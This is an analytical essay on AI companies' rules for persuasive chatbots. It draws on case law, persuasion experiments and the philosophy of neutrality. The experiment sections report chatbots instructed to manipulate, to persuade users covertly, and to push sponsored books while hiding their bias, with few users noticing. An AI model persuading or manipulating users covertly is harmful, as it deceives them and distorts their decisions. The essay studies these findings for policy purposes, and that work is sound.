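In *Chiles*, the Court decided how far a state may control what health professionals say. Colorado had banned licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and could fine those who did or take away their licences. The law expressly allowed counsellors to offer acceptance and support, or to assist with gender transition. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who uses only conversation, wanted to help clients who hoped to reduce unwanted attractions. Lower courts treated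 the ban as a regulation of medical treatment that affected speech only incidentally, so they held that Colorado needed only a rational justification.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to one in March 2026. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Chiles only speaks to her clients, and that the law let her express one view but not the other. He said that calling her words a "treatment" didn't turn them into conduct. He contrasted the law with a ban on outdoor fires, which may stop a protester from burning a flag because it applies whatever the fire expresses. The Court sent the case back for more rigorous review of the law as it applies to talk therapy. It left Colorado's ban on physical methods in place, and patients can still sue for malpractice if they prove that bad advice injured them.

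Gorsuch's best argument was that, under Colorado's reasoning, a state could have banned counsellors from affirming gay clients when American psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, argued that medicine can't be neutral between opposing views. She argued that a state must be able to discipline a dietician who tells an anorexic patient to eat less, even if it permits the opposite advice. She also argued that patients go to a professional for competence and can't sort good advice from bad by listening to a debate. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* warns that the ruling weakens states' power to protect children from harmful therapy.

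Both arguments have force, but in different situations. The history Gorsuch describes is a good reason not to enforce medical orthodoxy in public debate, where opponents can respond. It applies less well to a private consultation, where no opponent is present and the patient may act on the advice the same day. The clinic's chatbot falls between the two because it makes a public health case in thousands of private conversations.

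Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result but wrote that a health law that singled out a subject without taking a side would raise a harder question. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review personal medical recommendations, and a state law with the same requirement might fit that description. A state version of Anthropic's ban on false health information would be more vulnerable, because the Supreme Court has refused to treat all false statements as unprotected, and the sincere activist with the infertility warning is neither selling anything nor committing fraud.

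### Should companies borrow these standards?

Companies could choose to follow First Amendment standards, though no court can make them. The best reason is their power. A few companies supply the most capable models, and one that helped only one side of a referendum would distort the debate even though it isn't a government. Customers can't vote its managers out. In *Moody*, Thomas urged lower courts to consider the old law of common carriers, under which businesses such as railways had to serve all comers. Following First Amendment standards would also let companies draw on decades of decisions on awkward cases like the Christmas shepherds, and would give staff less room to favour causes they like.

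One argument against AI companies adopting the government's standard wholesale is that neutrality would stop them from refusing some harmful material. Kagan listed posts that platforms couldn't have disfavoured for their viewpoint under the Texas law, including posts that support Nazi ideology, encourage teenage suicide or recommend phony treatments. An AI company would face the same problem, and its own model would be writing the material, whereas a telephone company only carries its customers' calls. Another argument is that a government can fine or imprison a speaker, while a campaign that OpenAI rejects can go to Anthropic, use a model that anyone may download, or write its own letters.

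First Amendment doctrine also reflects a distrust of officials. Judges protect a candidate's lies partly because they don't want the government to decide what is true in politics. In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), the Supreme Court held that courts may not rule on the truth of religious doctrine either. An AI company can't jail anyone, so it has less reason than a government to tolerate a campaign's lies about a ballot measure. But its employees are no better than judges at assessing religious claims, such as those about the afterlife.

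International human rights law offers another standard. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows a state to restrict expression only if the restriction is clear enough for people to follow, serves a listed aim such as public health or other people's rights, and is necessary and proportionate to that aim. The UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) say that companies should respect human rights too, and in 2018 David Kaye, then the UN's expert on free expression, recommended that social media companies base their content rules on this body of law. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues used the same law as their benchmark for AI developers.

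This standard suits companies with customers in many countries, who have no reason to judge fairness by the American constitution. It also lets a company treat subjects differently if it can show why it needs to. But reasonable people can apply the same three conditions and disagree. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies a similar test under a different treaty, upheld the ban on the animal-rights advertisement by a single vote. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek has argued that human rights law leaves companies so much discretion that they can use its language to make their existing preferences look principled. The conditions were written for states, and it is unclear what should count as a legitimate aim for a business that also wants to protect its reputation.

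A company can borrow from both American law and human rights law. The American presumption against viewpoint-based rules is worth adopting, with published exceptions for cases like recruitment to ISIS, because it gives a firm answer where current politics might sway a proportionality test. The American ranking of political speech above commercial speech is less useful to a company, because it rests largely on a fear of government. The human rights test suits rules that single out a subject, because it rightly places the burden of justifying the rule on the company that makes it.

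OpenAI's ban on campaigning is fairly clear. Its aim of giving society time to adapt is harder to fit into the list in Article 19, although protecting other people's right to vote freely might qualify. The ban is weakest on necessity, because Anthropic now permits honest campaigning and relies on rules against deceit. If those rules keep deceptive campaigns off Anthropic's service, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that it needs to exclude honest ones. Their failure would give OpenAI better evidence for its ban than it has published so far.

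## Does AI persuasion work differently from one subject to another?

OpenAI originally banned campaigning because it didn't know how effective its tools might be for personalized persuasion. Researchers have since tested AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people. Their results don't show that AI is unusually persuasive on politics or religion, which would help a company justify singling out either subject. Chatbots have changed beliefs or choices in politics, commerce and health, but nobody appears to have run the experiment on religion. The size of the effect depends heavily on what the researchers compared the chatbot with, what they asked people to do, and whether people would have had the conversation without being paid.

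### Policy, finance and health in one study

Akbulut and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because they used one model and one basic design for three subjects. In the policy task, participants considered a real proposal from their own country, such as a reform of farm subsidies in India, and could then sign a petition and donate part of a bonus. In the finance task, they divided an imaginary sum between two fictional funds, one safe and one risky, and could stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health task, they chose between two fictional supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

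The study compared two chatbots, one manipulative and one with only a hidden goal, with information cards. The cards were also one-sided, so the researchers used an odds ratio to measure the chatbots' effect beyond that of one-sided text. In the policy task, for example, 174 people who read the cards switched to the side the cards favoured and 379 did not, odds of 0.46. With the chatbot that had only a hidden goal, 232 switched and 276 did not, odds of 0.84. Dividing 0.84 by 0.46 gives an odds ratio of 1.83. A ratio of 1 would mean the chatbot did no better than the cards.

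The table gives the share of people with each outcome, followed by the odds ratio in brackets. People count as having strengthened their belief if they started out neutral or leaning the persuader's way and then moved at least half of the remaining distance.

| Outcome | Persuader | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | Cards | 31% | 35% | 46% |
| | Hidden goal only | 46% (1.83) | 62% (3.05) | 41% (0.79) |
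| | Manipulative | 49% (2.10) | 65% (3.44) | 55% (1.42) |
| Strengthened belief | Cards | 47% | 17% | 58% |
| | Hidden goal only | 55% (1.39) | 42% (3.53) | 50% (0.73) |
| | Manipulative | 56% (1.46) | 49% (4.76) | 59% (1.04) |
| Signed a petition or asked for expert advice | Cards | 34% | 17% | 20% |
| | Hidden goal only | 39% (1.25) | 19% (1.16) | 21% (1.05) |
| | Manipulative | 40% (1.34) | 20% (1.20) | 21% (1.07) |
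| Committed money | Cards | 12% | 52% | 10% |
| | Hidden goal only | 15% (1.25) | 60% (1.38) | 10% (1.02) |
| | Manipulative | 15% (1.25) | 62% (1.52) | 11% (1.16) |

By odds ratio, the chatbots were most effective in finance and least effective in health, where the chatbot with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. By percentage, however, the manipulative chatbot got more people to switch sides in health than in policy, and strengthened more people's beliefs in health than in finance. Its odds ratios in health are low because the cards did so well there. The health cards were presented as reviews from a focus group, with headlines like "Out cold in 15 minutes!", while the finance cards were presented as analysts' opinions. Participants also found the health chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable than the others, which the researchers think may be partly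 due to the model's safety training.

The ranking therefore depends on what a company wants to know. The odds ratios are more useful for measuring what AI adds to existing advertising. The percentages are more relevant to how many people end up agreeing with the persuader, although some might have changed their minds without any message. Neither measure cleanly separates the effect of the subject from that of the task. A preference between two unfamiliar sleeping tablets is easier to change than a view on farm subsidies, and staking a bonus that might double is more tempting than donating one. The health task also involved choosing a product, so its result is more relevant to the shop's chatbot than to the clinic's.

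Results also differed by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States, 22 showed a significant difference. A company that restricted a subject because people were easier to persuade on it would have a similar reason to restrict a country where people were easier to persuade.

The study also tested whether manipulation works. Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of the manipulative chatbot's replies and 8.8% of the other chatbot's, but the two did not differ significantly on any outcome in the policy task. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, and maligning an out-group with more. These are only correlations, and the model was unreliable on borderline cases, where it agreed with human raters 57% of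 the time.

A campaign that obeys a rule against manipulation may therefore lose little persuasive power. A supplement seller may lose more, since the manipulative chatbot got 55% of people to switch supplements and the non-manipulative one got 41%.

### Political conversations

Experiments on politics are larger and more numerous. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models with 76,977 British adults, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. The most persuasive version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved them by almost 12 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

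The study, which *Science* published in December 2025, largely answers OpenAI's original question about personalization. The researchers gave some models the participant's opinion and reasons, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Instructing a model to rely on facts and evidence worked better, moving people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. The techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

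Facts also seem to matter when the subject is a candidate. The same month, *Nature* published experiments that Lin and colleagues ran with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the AI systems in those experiments persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, moved opinion by 6.9 points, and AI moved it by 5.9 points more.

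The most likely explanation is that the AI wrote more. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims. Participants' suspicion that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was wrong.

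Most of the persuasive effect fades within months. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, after five to ten months, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

The same team tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average and the canvassers by 7 pence. Four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate, though a charity would already have received the first gift.

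In all these studies, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search and voice features, and 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota used it. After four weeks, some participants' assistants began arguing against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Other participants kept an ordinary assistant for the next eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

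Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If participants had voted on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would have been 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

The covert version did badly partly because basic income seldom came up. The assistant raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. Those who did heard a median of 54 words about it per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. Participants with the covert assistant were also slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly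 less willing to recommend it.

The covert figure applies to the danger that an AI company secretly instructs its own assistant to favour a policy. The campaign's chatbot is more like the open conversation, because it declares its purpose and stays on the subject. But researchers paid the study's participants to reply, and nobody pays the voters who receive the campaign's message, so the campaign should expect to move far fewer than 21 in every 100 people on its list. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent or polarized contest.

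### Shopping with a chatbot

Covert persuasion worked much better when people were shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of more than 5,000. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top, and others talked to one of five leading models.

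With the search page, 22.4% of participants chose a sponsored book, close to the 20% expected by chance. A chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally raised this to 26.8%, not a significant difference. A chatbot told to persuade raised it to 61.2%. Adding clear "Sponsored" labels and an advance warning lowered that to 55.5%, but the drop was not statistically significant. A chatbot told to hide what it was doing still got 40.7% of participants to choose a sponsored book, and fewer than one in six of them noticed any bias.

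The chatbots worked partly by making the other books less appealing. They praised nearly all the sponsored books, but the strongest predictors of someone choosing a sponsored book were the chatbot casting doubt on the other books and describing them blandly. Personalization also predicted success, though less strongly. A rule against false claims would miss most of this, because the chatbots rarely fabricated anything outright, and a bland description of a good book isn't a false claim.

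Participants didn't seem to regret their choices much. Between 30% and 39% in each group preferred to keep their book rather than take the dollar researchers offered for it, and the groups did not differ significantly. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5 percentage points fewer in the persuasion groups wanted to keep theirs. The experiment covered a single session and a cheap product, so it can't show whether customers would come to distrust such a chatbot or whether it could sell them something expensive, such as a car.

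The book experiment's results probably differ from the basic-income study's more because of the situation than the subject. A shopper asks for a recommendation, so the chatbot doesn't have to change the topic, and she has no opinion yet of most of the books. Someone who asks a chatbot which of two unfamiliar council candidates to vote for is in a similar position. The book experiment suggests that keeping advertisements separate from answers, as OpenAI says it does in ChatGPT, protects users better than a label does.

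### Conversations about vaccines

Two trials have tested chatbots much like the clinic's, both on vaccination against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer. In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain to one of four groups. Two groups talked for at least three minutes to a version of GPT-4o that had been given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. The third group read official leaflets for at least three minutes, and the fourth received nothing.

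Immediately afterwards, the leaflets had raised parents' stated intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations compared with no message. The chatbot with the model's usual style raised it by 0.48, and one with a chattier style by 0.33. By day 45, only the leaflets still had an effect, of 0.17 standard deviations. No group reported significantly more vaccinations than the parents who received no message, though 45 days is a short time to arrange one. Parents in the chatbot groups were also more likely to drop out before the first measurement.

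Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, got a more encouraging result in China. They randomized 180 school classes and analysed data from 2,671 parents of girls who had not had the vaccine. Half could use a GPT-4 chatbot that drew on a database of official information for two weeks, with a reminder every four days. The other half had only the usual local promotion. By the end, 7.1% of daughters in the chatbot group had received the vaccine or had an appointment for it, against 1.8% in the control group. Most of these were appointments, and only 1.3% of daughters in the chatbot group and 0.1% in the control group had received a dose.

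Parents with the chatbot were no more willing to vaccinate than before, and their confidence in the vaccine rose no more than in the control group. But 49.1% of them consulted a health professional about it, compared with 17.6% of the control group. An experiment that measured only beliefs would have missed this, the chatbot's main effect. The chatbot seems to have helped parents who were already willing to vaccinate take the next step, by answering questions about side effects, eligibility and cost, and perhaps just by reminding them.

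The control groups explain some of the difference between the trials. Sehgal and colleagues compared the chatbot with a good leaflet, while Hou and colleagues compared it with ordinary local promotion. In politics, Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Because the vaccine leaflets were about 600 words long, these figures don't show whether conversation helps more in politics than in health or only appears to because it was compared with a shorter text.

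Both trials tested a chatbot that recommended vaccination, so they don't show how persuasive the activist's chatbot would be with its infertility warning. Results from politics give some reason for concern, because inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

### The missing experiment on religion

No published randomized experiment appears to have tested whether talking to an AI changes anyone's religious beliefs or affiliation. Among the closest work, *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) examines how models reply to people thinking of joining or leaving a religion, but does not measure how those replies affect them.

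Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues published studies of robot preachers in 2023. As Zheng, Law and colleagues summarize them in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, exposure to the robots undermined religious commitment. A church's chatbot might not have the same effect, because answering one person's doubts in private is very different from a physical robot preaching to an audience. Weaker commitment also isn't the same as leaving a religion or joining another.

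Zheng and colleagues surveyed 695 Americans in 2025 and found that more religious people asked chatbots for moral advice more often. This was mainly because they sought moral advice more often in general, and partly because they gave AI more authority on moral questions. Believers may therefore be more open to a religious chatbot than their leaders' warnings about AI suggest, and perhaps also to one from a rival faith. The surveys can't show whether the advice changes what they believe.

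Some users say chatbots have influenced their faith. One Christian quoted in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) wrote, "I feel like I'm starting to turn to ChatGPT more than to God." Other users treated a chatbot as a logical authority for criticizing doctrine. These accounts show that people have such conversations without a researcher prompting them, but not how often the conversations change anyone's religion, or in which direction.

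Results from other fields support opposite guesses about religious persuasion. Religious belief is often tied to family, community and habit, which a nine-minute chat can't replace, so effects might be smaller than in politics. But chatbots have also weakened beliefs that people expected to be hard to change. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. If AI persuades through the number of factual claims it makes, it may be good at arguing about the historical evidence for the resurrection but less able to make someone feel at home in a congregation.

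Researchers could at least narrow this down by recruiting adults who are already exploring religion and randomly assigning them to a church's chatbot, an atheist group's chatbot or one that explains several positions without taking sides. They could measure belief immediately, then ask about attendance, prayer and affiliation a year later. They would need many participants, because few people change religion in a given year, and an ethics board might object to trying to convert people for research. A company that already hosts religious chatbots could learn something more cheaply by surveying consenting users over time, but without random assignment it couldn't tell whether the chatbot had changed people or attracted people who were already changing.

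### What the results can support in a policy

The experiments measure outcomes that have no common scale, such as a choice between books, a rating of a policy and a vaccine appointment. A company that restricted subjects in order of measured persuasiveness would probably start with shopping and investment, which OpenAI's usage policy mostly leaves to general rules, but that order would be no more defensible than one that put politics first. Because the experiments don't show that AI is especially good at persuading voters, a ban on campaigning needs a reason based on the consequences of political persuasion.

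The evidence weakens one argument for OpenAI's ban on campaigns tailoring messages to individuals or segments of voters, since the largest study found that personalization added less than half a point. OpenAI could reply that targeting does other harm, such as reducing privacy or letting a candidate promise different things to different people. It could also point out that an open conversation moves opinion considerably even when the argument is general, which would be a reason to worry about campaign chatbots even if they used no information about the voter.

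Rules on accuracy have stronger support. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that listeners could barely detect false claims, so a company can't assume that listeners will protect themselves. That finding comes from politics, but it gives no reason to think people are better at checking claims about supplements. Requiring a label may still be worthwhile for honesty's sake, but the book experiment gives little reason to expect a label to make a chatbot much less persuasive.

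A company could also limit the length and speed of a chatbot's replies when it is trying to persuade. In these experiments, this was the only measure that reduced AI to being about as persuasive as skilled people. The company could apply the limits to a church, a campaign, a shop and a clinic without judging what any of them says. However, the limits would hinder people who want a full answer, including parents with a dozen questions about a vaccine.

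How long a persuasive effect must last depends on the subject. A shop needs it to last until the customer pays, a campaign until polling day and a clinic until the appointment, while a church hopes it will last a lifetime. The effects in the political studies faded quickly, but a campaign can work around this by saving its conversations for the last week. AI companies therefore have a better reason to restrict campaign chatbots shortly before a vote than to ban them all year. No one has measured how much religious chatbots persuade people at first or how much of that effect lasts, so a company can't cite evidence of their effects to justify either allowing or banning them.

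## Is viewpoint neutrality a coherent aim?

OpenAI refuses to help either side in a referendum and Anthropic helps both, so each company can call its rule neutral. But *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no AI system can be truly neutral about politics, although developers can come closer to neutrality. Political philosophers have debated the same question for decades, mostly in relation to states and "conceptions of the good", which are views about what makes a life worth living. Their definitions of neutrality also fit a company deciding which persuaders to serve.

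### One ban, two religions

Suppose an AI company forbids all automated proselytizing. In one town, the rule applies to an established church with twenty parishes, a school and 40,000 members, most of whom grew up in it. It also applies to a new religion with no building and 30 members, half of them recruited by its chatbot. The ban will barely affect the church, but it may end the new religion.

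Under *neutrality of effects*, a policy must not make one view more successful than its rivals unless another policy offsets the difference. The ban fails this test. The company could make it pass by letting only the new religion use chatbots, but the church would be unlikely to consider that neutral. Lifting the ban wouldn't equalize the effects either, because the church can afford many more conversations. Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, objects that almost no policy would pass. Even the basic freedoms would fail, because boring ways of life lose followers when people are free to leave them. Patten takes this argument partly from Kymlicka (1989), in *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality*. Richard Arneson, a critic of neutrality, adds that a state would owe compensation to any sect that failed to attract members, according to *Political Liberalism and the False Neutrality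 Objection*.

*Neutrality of justification* requires that the reasons for a policy not include a judgment that one view is better than another. The ban passes if the company explains that lonely people find it hard to turn away a persistent chatbot, but fails if it explains that new religions are mostly cults. Most philosophers who defend neutrality defend this version, and Kymlicka attributed it to John Rawls, the most influential of them. Rawls also endorsed a similar principle, *neutrality of aim*, under which a state may do nothing "intended to favor or promote" one view over another. If the company's executives privately wanted to protect the established church, their ban isn't neutral in aim, even if their published reason was about loneliness.

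Patten finds both of these too permissive. A state might make the majority's religion official to increase citizens' respect for the government, without judging the religion to be true. The reason and the aim are neutral, but the state has still favoured one religion. An AI company would do something similar if it let only established churches run conversion chatbots because they attract fewer complaints.

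Patten's alternative is *neutrality of treatment*, which requires policies to accommodate rival views equally. In one of Patten's examples, a town opens a field to any team that signs up. Many residents want to play softball, but too few want to play cricket to make up a game. The town is still neutral because it gives both groups the same permission. The ban on automated proselytizing is neutral in the same way, since both religions lose the same permission, but the exemption for established churches is not neutral.

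Equal treatment may not be enough for neutrality. *Political Liberalism and the False Neutrality Objection* describes a counterexample from the philosopher Chiara Cordelli, in which a state helps every outlook equally because its official doctrine is that God commands it. An atheist gets the same help as everyone else but lives under a state religion. Patten has since accepted that other principles could supplement neutrality of treatment. Tahzib (2019), in an Oxford doctoral thesis, similarly argues that neutrality combines effects, justification and intention.

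### Baselines and silence

*The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) defends the best-known attack on neutrality, made by Joseph Raz. In Raz's example, Somalia and Ethiopia are at war, and Uruguay has traded with neither. It could supply something useful to both armies that only one of them is short of. Selling it would give the country with the shortage an advantage, while withholding it would leave that country worse off than it might have been. Most people would say that starting to sell breaks neutrality, but only because they treat the absence of trade as the normal state of affairs, or *baseline*. Raz argues that there are always other baselines, which lead to conflicting verdicts, and no rational grounds for choosing between them. Wojciech Sadurski replied that the right baseline is what the warring countries could rationally expect from outsiders. Iwasa answers that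 rational expectations can differ too.

An AI company has the same difficulty. Whether it does a church a favour by selling it a chatbot, or burdens the church by refusing, depends on whether customers are normally entitled to buy one. The company doesn't have to settle this to treat rival groups equally, because giving a church and an atheist group the same permission is equal treatment on either view.

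The problem returns when the company has to measure equality. A cap of 1,000 messages a day for each organisation gives the church and the new religion the same allowance. A cap of one message a day for each member gives the church 40,000 and the new religion 30. Patten concedes that neutrality of treatment needs a measure of what each side receives that isn't just a measure of how well each side then does. The cap per organisation meets this condition better, because membership size partly reflects past success in recruiting. The church might still reply that it speaks for more people, and no definition of neutrality can prove it wrong.

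Staying out of a dispute can also favour one side. The philosopher Alan Montefiore gave the example of a father whose two children each ask him to take their side in a quarrel. The older, stronger child wins whether the father stays out or helps both equally. Fisher and colleagues argue that inaction in politics likewise favours whichever side is already stronger. The company's ban on automated proselytizing has this effect, because the church keeps its school and its parishes.

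Raz accepted that the father who stays out may be neutral, but thought him unfair to the younger child. On this view, the example shows that neutrality can be wrong, not that it is impossible. Letting the stronger side win is not always wrong either, since a referee who applies the rules usually does so, and nobody expects the referee to help the weaker team.

Iwasa also argues from arithmetic. Suppose one citizen wants −4 units of something and another wants 6. A state that provides 1 unit is equally far from both wishes. If a third citizen who wants exactly 1 moves in, providing 1 favours the newcomer, and no other number is equally far from all three. The state could get close to neutrality by providing 1,000, which is about equally far from all three, but nobody wants that much. A ban on all campaigning is neutral in a similar way, because it gives no campaign what it wants. A company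 that permits all sides largely avoids Iwasa's argument, because the church and the atheist group each write their own messages and the company doesn't have to choose one amount of religion for the whole town.

Finally, Iwasa objects that the case for neutrality isn't neutral, because it favors a particular kind of politics that a theocrat, for example, would reject. Patten agrees that neutrality rests on other values but denies that this is a problem. The United States could stay neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship, and it would still be neutral. An AI company may likewise be neutral because it wants customers from every party. The values behind neutrality also explain its limits. Patten bases neutrality on people's fair opportunity to live by their own outlook, so he doesn't extend it to outlooks that would deny others that opportunity. OpenAI can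 use the same argument to justify helping people who discourage others from joining ISIS but not people who recruit for it.

### False claims and closed questions

Even-handedness can mislead, as when a chatbot presents the cases for and against measles vaccination at equal length and so suggests that experts are evenly divided. Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism". They also warn that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a developer who insists on balance may have to include misinformation.

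A company can avoid this by holding rivals to the same standard of evidence instead of giving their claims equal credit. Under Anthropic's ban on false health information, for example, reviewers would treat the activist and the clinic alike by removing both the activist's claim that a vaccine causes infertility and the clinic's claim that the vaccine has no side effects. Removing only the activist's claim would favour the clinic.

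Someone must still decide which disputes are open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) describes a restricted principle under which a state stays neutral only between ideals that reason cannot rank. But people disagree about what reason can rank. Crooked Timber's *Liberal Neutrality Conference* reports a talk in which Arneson doubted that disagreement about whether gay sex is good was reasonable. Fisher and colleagues note that Rawls deliberately left the word "reasonable" vague. A company that may declare any dispute closed can exclude one side and still call itself neutral.

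A company could limit this power by treating individual claims, rather than whole topics, as settled. Researchers can check whether a vaccine causes infertility, but not whether gay sex is morally good. The company could then reject the infertility claim without taking a position on whether parents should vaccinate. Some activists distrust the research itself, so people would still dispute which claims are settled, but the company would have far fewer decisions to defend.

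Liberal Currents' *Defending Neutrality* objects that critics begin with the hardest cases and conclude that neutrality is infeasible. It begins with an easy one, noting that Americans expect their government to give Jews and Christians equal freedom without deciding whether Jesus was divine. An AI company can do the same for its customers, even if it can't say exactly which political disputes are reasonable.

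### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues give several other reasons for thinking political neutrality is impossible. Moderates hold a political position too, so the middle ground between left and right isn't neutral. Developers train models on text and ratings from people who have biases. And because a model's answers are partly random, a model that is balanced on average can still give a lopsided answer. The researchers still think neutrality is worth approximating because it respects people's freedom to make up their own minds. They propose eight techniques for approximating it, some for single answers, some for a whole system, and one for all the systems in use.

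| Level | Technique | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may miss information they need |
| Single answer | Avoidance | The model offers related facts without answering | The chosen facts may hint at a view |
| Single answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide what is reasonable |
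| Single answer | Output transparency | The model gives a biased answer and labels it | The answer may still sway people |
| Whole system | Uniform neutrality | The model answers alike whoever asks, and treats similar topics alike | Users get no personalized help |
| Whole system | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own leaning | Users may become more set in their views |
| Whole system | System transparency | The developer publishes the system's leanings | The leanings remain |
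| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different leanings compete | Contradictory answers may confuse users |

The researchers compare the techniques on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and users' control. Uniform neutrality is the only one they credit with four of these five qualities, and it is the closest to Patten's neutrality of treatment.

They are encouraged by Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", but Iwasa reads Raz as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality. Raz's argument about baselines also makes approximation hard to judge, because people who disagree about the baseline will disagree about which of two systems is closer to neutral. A developer can partly answer this by saying which kind of neutrality it wants to approximate. For example, it can then test whether a model answers conservatives and liberals alike, without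 claiming that the answers have equal effects on elections.

The techniques are meant for what a model says, and they work differently when applied as rules for customers. OpenAI's ban on campaigning is a form of refusal. A company that lets a church and an atheist group each build a one-sided chatbot is closer to reflective neutrality, because it gives both customers the same service even though neither chatbot is balanced. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules differ, which provides a modest kind of neutrality through diversity. That diversity would disappear if all the leading companies adopted OpenAI's rule.

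### Deciding what a message is about

A company with a rule about politics or religion must first decide which messages the rule covers. This is difficult for moderators, as it was for Minnesota officials when they tried to keep "political" clothing out of polling stations. The decision also gives whoever makes it an opportunity to favour one side.

The same message about abortion can count as health, political or religious persuasion. A charity might write, "Your baby deserves a chance, and we can help with the rent." If the message goes to a woman who is considering an abortion, it concerns a decision about her own body. If it goes to every voter in the week before an abortion referendum, it looks political, and if it ends with an invitation to Mass, it is religious too. Because the wording about the baby doesn't change, a moderator does better to consider what the sender wants the recipient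 to do. The same test applies to an abortion clinic that writes, "You have a choice, and we can see you this week." If political persuasion faces stricter rules than health persuasion, a moderator who files the clinic's message under health and the charity's under politics favours the clinic, even though the company has no rule against either view.

Arguments about vaccine mandates mix claims of fact with demands for a law. A doctors' association might write that a vaccine is safe and that schools should require it. Opponents of the mandate might accept that the vaccine is safe but want parents to decide. Under a ban on campaigning, both messages count as political if the mandate is on the ballot. A careless moderator might classify the first as medical information and the second as ideology, or treat an argument about parents' rights as false health information. The company can reduce such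 mistakes by checking any safety claim against the evidence and treating both positions on the law alike.

A paid spiritual retreat is harder to classify. Suppose an organiser charges $900 for a weekend of prayer and promises that it will heal depression. Rules about honest selling, medical evidence and exploiting vulnerable people can all apply at once. The organiser would have to be truthful about the price and drop the promise of a cure, but wouldn't have to prove that guests will feel closer to God. A ban on automated proselytizing would be harder to apply, because a moderator would have to decide whether the retreat was a commercial product or religious outreach. If the company exempted commerce from the ban, missionaries could avoid it by charging a token fee. People selling fake cures could likewise avoid the health rules by adding a prayer if the company exempted religion from them.

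The last case is a pastor who uses OpenAI's model to draft a sermon telling people to vote no on a ballot measure, preaches it on Sunday, and then wants to send a personalized version to 5,000 households. OpenAI appears to allow the draft but not the mailing. Exempting the mailing because it is religious would give churches a political privilege that trade unions lack. But if the company counted every sermon on a moral question as political, a church could not send out "Thou shalt not kill" during a referendum on the death penalty. The company could not classify that message by what the sender asks for, because it doesn't mention voting. It would need a published rule, such as counting a message as political only if it refers to the vote, and would have to apply the rule to a humanist society's lecture as well.

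### A filter for proselytizing

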